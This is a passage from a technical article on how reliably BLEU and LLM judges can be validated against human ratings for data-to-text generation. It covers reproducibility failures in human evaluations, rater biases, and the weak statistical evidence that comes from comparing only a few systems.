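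The procedure then repeats the comparison, setting aside each of the other annotators in turn, and corrects for the number of tests. A model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which means two out of three.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, none of which covers data-to-text generation or SQL. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. With instructions alone, no model passed on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, whose summaries Narayanan later used. In repeated samples of 100 SummEval items, adding four rated examples to the prompt raised the average share of annotators that the model beat to 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 77% for GPT-4o-mini.

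A judge model can give ratings close to people's and still be poor at telling good outputs from bad. On SummEval, a small Mistral model was at least as close to the other annotators as the person set aside on 62% of items, even though its ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.12. GPT-4o was at least as close on 48% of items, with a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings. When people give most texts similar marks, a judge can stay close to them by giving every text the usual mark. Fluent data-to-text outputs also receive similar marks, so the test should be reported with a correlation or a count of detected errors.

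Another practical obstacle is that the original test suits a fixed group that rates the same items, whereas crowdworkers usually rate different ones. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that agreement within the group does not fall by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items are often enough, so a developer could repeat the test for each new generation of systems, with items drawn from their outputs.

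## How reliable the human ratings and the statistics are

Researchers validate BLEU, F1 and LLM judges against human ratings, so faulty ratings can make a good metric look bad, or the reverse. Experts disagree even about SQL queries, which they can run. Generated prose is harder to judge, and researchers often don't agree on what they are asking raters to assess.

### Fifteen meanings of fluency

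*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019 at two specialist language-generation conferences. These papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 names. When the researchers grouped the evaluations by what people had actually judged, they found 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings. Some papers used it for grammar, others for readability, for how human a text seemed, or for a mixture of these.

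More than half of the papers defined none of their criteria, and for 311 of the 478 evaluations, the papers did not report the question that raters answered. These omissions also make the review's own counts approximate. When annotators tried to identify which quality each evaluation measured in ten other papers, even the five who agreed best had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25.

Two studies can therefore report different correlations between BLEU and "fluency" without contradicting each other. Some questions, such as "how grammatical and readable is this text?", also combine more than one quality. Raters may then reasonably disagree about a grammatical but confusing sentence, with one marking it down and another giving it full marks.

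### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

In the ReproHum project, 20 partner laboratories set out to repeat published human evaluations. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a search found 177 papers, of which 116 had a suitable evaluation that was not too expensive to repeat. Authors replied for 39% of these, and the project obtained all the necessary details for only 15 (13%). Information was most often missing because the author, usually a graduate student at the time, had moved on and not kept the files.

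In a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimate that researchers could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with help from the original authors. A random sample also gave 5%, but that was one paper out of 20, so the true share could easily be several times higher.

The team chose six experiments to repeat and at first found flaws in five. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in all six. One published script would have shown raters the same system's outputs twice and left another system out, though the original researchers said they introduced this mistake after the experiment, while documenting their code. Another program kept only the last error in each sentence, so it undercounted errors in sentences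 with more than one.

In a seventh experiment, the original researchers discarded ratings that were too far from the median. Cleaning the data this way can itself produce a high agreement figure. Thomson and colleagues illustrate the effect with four ratings of one sentence (1, 1, 2 and 0). The rule removes the 2 and the 0, leaving two people in perfect agreement. The standard version of the rule, which allows three times the distance, would have kept all four ratings.

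Belz and colleagues compared the original and repeated rankings of systems in five pairs of studies, using evaluations that other teams had already repeated. None of the repeats preserved the order on every criterion, and the order matched in only three of 13 comparisons. Requiring the same order is a strict test, since two nearly equal systems can change places by chance. Correlations between the rankings are more informative. In a repeated evaluation of generated company descriptions, Spearman's correlation was about 0.4 for semantic adequacy, 0.3 for information coverage and 0.2 for grammatical correctness.

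Grammatical correctness had the lowest of these correlations even though its average scores changed least between the two studies. When systems have similar scores, a small change can reorder them.

*ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) suggests one reason for such differences. It repeated an evaluation of fluency, then varied it by recruiting a broader range of people, asking the same people again later, and changing the definition of fluency. It concludes that the original study collected too few ratings for meaningful comparisons and that its task may have been ambiguous.

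ReproHum researchers now correct and standardise an experiment, have it run twice, and compare the two new runs with each other. This should show how repeatable a well-run evaluation is, but it can't show whether the published result was right.

Unreliable ratings limit how strongly any automatic score can correlate with them. If two independent runs of a human evaluation correlate at 0.4, a score that measured the true quality perfectly would correlate with either run at only about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. A low correlation between a score and human ratings may therefore be due to unreliable ratings.

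### Biases that more ratings don't remove

Random errors shrink as researchers average more ratings, but a bias that raters share does not. For example, Dušek and Kasner compared their accuracy check with WebNLG ratings in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* and found that people tended to give lower accuracy scores to correct texts that were ungrammatical or poorly organised. The GEM ratings of content and language were also closely related.

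This bias can make a score look sensitive to accuracy when it isn't. Suppose that accuracy and fluency are unrelated and vary equally, and that people's accuracy ratings equal true accuracy plus half of fluency. A score that measured only fluency would then correlate with the accuracy ratings at 0.45, while a perfect measure of accuracy would correlate with them at 0.89. Some of BLEU's agreement with accuracy ratings could arise this way.

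The rating scale can also shift as systems improve, as Sedoc and colleagues suspect happened with the GEM ratings. Some statistical adjustments have the same effect. In translation competitions, organisers correct for strict and lenient raters by subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. If a rater gives a text 80, and their scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the text's adjusted score is +2. If later systems raise the average to 85 and reduce the standard deviation to 5, the same text with the same rating gets −1.

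If raters become stricter as systems improve, the order of systems within one competition needn't change. Pooling ratings from different years is a problem, though, because a score that correctly ranks newer systems above older ones will seem wrong when compared with the human ratings. Having the same raters judge some old outputs alongside the new ones would reveal the change in standards.

Crowdworkers can now ask a language model for a rating. If they copy it, a comparison between an LLM judge and human raters is partly a comparison between language models. Of the papers in the ReproHum search that named their type of rater, 60% used crowdworkers.

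For example, suppose an LLM judge's ratings correlate at 0.5 with those of honest raters, whose ratings also correlate at 0.5 with each other. If 30% of the collected ratings are copies of the judge's, and all ratings have the same average and spread, the judge's correlation with the collected ratings rises to 0.65 (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1). Agreement between raters rises only to about 0.55, which would not look odd. BLEU's correlation would not rise by a comparable amount, so the LLM judge's advantage over BLEU would look larger than it is.

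Copying from a different model would have a smaller effect, but two models often share errors. The WebNLG ratings of 2017 and 2020 predate ChatGPT, so they almost certainly don't have this problem, though the systems they cover are old. The GEM ratings came from Mechanical Turk, and the problem is suspected there but not confirmed.

### Six systems and 720 possible orders

Even with perfect ratings, a handful of systems gives little statistical evidence. Spearman's correlation for n systems without ties is

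ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. For six systems, as in GEM's English comparison, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. If two neighbours change places, each has a rank difference of 1, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94. Two separate swaps of neighbours give 0.89.

There are 720 ways to rank six systems, all equally likely if a score ranks them at random. One order matches the human ranking exactly, and five differ from it by one swap of neighbours. These six orders are the only ones with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.94, so the chance of a correlation that high is 6/720, or 0.0083. A two-sided test also counts equally strong disagreement, which doubles the p-value to 0.017.

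Statistical software often uses an approximation instead of counting. It computes

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and looks up the p-value in a standard table. The approximation works well for large samples but gives p-values that are too small here.

| Difference from people's order | ρ | Orders at least this close | Exact p | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0 |
| One swap of neighbours | 0.94 | 6 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
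| Two separate swaps | 0.89 | 12 | 0.033 | 0.019 |

A paper that uses the approximation would report a correlation of 0.94 as significant at the 1% level, but it is significant only at the 5% level under the exact test.

Neither figure is corrected for multiple tests. The GEM comparison tested four automatic scores and the averaged LLM judges on four criteria each, which makes 20 tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a p-value must be below 0.0025. With six systems, even a perfect match would fail, since its exact p-value is 0.0028. People ranked most of the systems in the same order on every criterion, so the tests overlap heavily and this correction is too strict. But with only six systems, even a milder correction would be hard to pass.

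A significant result also shows only that a score does better than random ordering. Suppose a score always separated the best three of six systems from the worst three but ordered the systems within each group by chance. Its average correlation would be 0.77, and it would reach 0.94 or more in 5 of 36 cases (14%), yet it would be useless for choosing between two of the best three systems.

Smaller comparisons provide even weaker evidence. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's error counts with people's on four systems, using only 12 texts per system in each domain. Under the usual assumptions, the two-sided p-value of a Pearson correlation over four systems is 1 minus its absolute value. Their highest correlation, 0.94, therefore has a p-value of 0.06, and their lowest, 0.73, has a p-value of 0.27. Positive correlations in all five domains are more persuasive than one alone, but the five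 results are not independent because they all come from the same four systems.

A correlation over nine systems is only somewhat more reliable than one over fewer. *XQDT* (2026) introduces a score based on language models and tests it on the 2017 WebNLG outputs. For single texts, this score had higher rank correlations with human ratings of semantic adequacy than the other scores tested, but several of those did better for whole systems. The paper warns that correlations over nine systems are sensitive to small changes. A Pearson correlation of 0.90 over nine systems has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.98, which is too wide to separate most competing scores.

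### Outliers, close pairs and ties

Machine translation researchers met these problems earlier because they had more systems and more ratings. Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten from the 22 English–German systems of 2019. Whenever a sample included the worst system, every score they plotted had a correlation above 0.97 with human ratings. Outliers also hid differences between the scores. The correlation of YiSi-1, a score that compares word vectors, was only 0.02 higher than BLEU's with all the systems included, but 0.11 higher without the two outliers.

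To test whether scores become less reliable as systems improve, they computed correlations for small groups of neighbouring systems, from the worst to the best. They found no consistent trend, but concluded that they had too few systems to tell. A score may be just as unreliable for any group of similar systems as for the best ones.

Small BLEU gains are often misleading, and checking a second automatic score gives limited protection. In a comparison of 1,362 pairs of translation systems from 2019, BLEU and the edit-based score TER shared 80% of their errors, and more than half of each score's errors were common to all five scores tested. These percentages may not hold for data-to-text generation.

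Organisers of translation competitions have changed their methods several times in response to such problems. In 2014 they replaced Spearman's correlation with Pearson's, because a rank correlation drops sharply when a score swaps systems of nearly equal quality. Pearson's correlation proved sensitive to outliers, and the organisers later adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a score and human raters put in the same order. If a score swaps two neighbouring systems in a ranking of six, 14 of the 15 pairs are still in the right order, so its pairwise accuracy is 93%.

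Pairwise accuracy is simple to interpret and can combine pairs from several languages, but easy pairs still inflate it. If a score orders five good systems at random and correctly places a sixth, much worse system last, it orders on average five of the ten close pairs and all five easy pairs correctly. Its average accuracy is 67%, although it does no better than chance on the close pairs. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for close pairs.

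A later version of pairwise accuracy takes uncertainty into account. Suppose the human ratings give 55% confidence that system A is better than system B, while the automatic score gives 45%. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts this as a full error. The later version subtracts the difference between the two confidence levels from 1 and gives 0.9, because both results indicate that the systems are nearly equal.

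Ties matter most when comparing single texts. Many pairs of fluent outputs contain no errors, so people rate them equally. BLEU almost never gives two different texts the same score, whereas an LLM judge that uses whole numbers often does. If people tie 60 of 100 pairs and the evaluation counts ties, BLEU can agree with them on at most about 40 pairs, while a judge that gave every text a 7 would agree on 60.

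Recent translation evaluations reduce this unfairness by choosing a threshold for each score and treating differences below it as ties. BLEU can then be counted as correct when human raters find two texts about equally good. But the judge that always answers 7 still gets 60%, so a study should report how many pairs the human raters tied and how each score does on the rest.

### What an adequate validation study would need

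To test whether BLEU can rank current data-to-text systems, researchers would need more strong systems than any of the WebNLG or GEM comparisons of language models had. A dozen would give 66 pairs to compare. A few of the systems should produce accurate but clumsy text, as GEM's rules-only program does, to show whether a score tracks accuracy or fluency. Researchers should also report the results without those few systems.

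The inputs should be newer than the training data of every model in the study, including the judges. Quintd provides such inputs but no references, so people would have to write several references for each input, without help from a language model. Computing BLEU with one reference, then two, then all of them would show how much of BLEU's failure comes from having too few references.

Trained raters could check accuracy by marking errors and omissions against the data. Other people, who don't see the data, could judge fluency, which would at least keep factual errors from affecting those ratings. Supervising raters would make it harder for them to consult a language model. Howcroft and colleagues recommend publishing each criterion's name and definition along with the exact instructions and questions. Thomson and colleagues also recommend running a pilot, having a second person check the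 code, and preregistering the rules for excluding data.

The number of texts depends on how small a difference the study must detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between two systems that write for the same inputs, it needs about

n = 7.84 × (s / D)²

texts, where D is the true difference in average ratings and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single texts. If s is 1.5 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.3 requires about 200 texts and a difference of 0.1 about 1,800. Having three people rate 200 texts from each of 12 systems on four criteria would take 28,800 ratings, less than half of what GEM collected for English. Researchers could then collect extra ratings for the closest pairs.

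The study would also need many close pairs of systems. If a score agreed with people on 14 of 20 pairs, its accuracy would be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 46% to 88%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. With 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%. Even that interval would be somewhat too narrow, because pairs that share a system are not independent. It would therefore be better to draw the close pairs from several tasks or languages.
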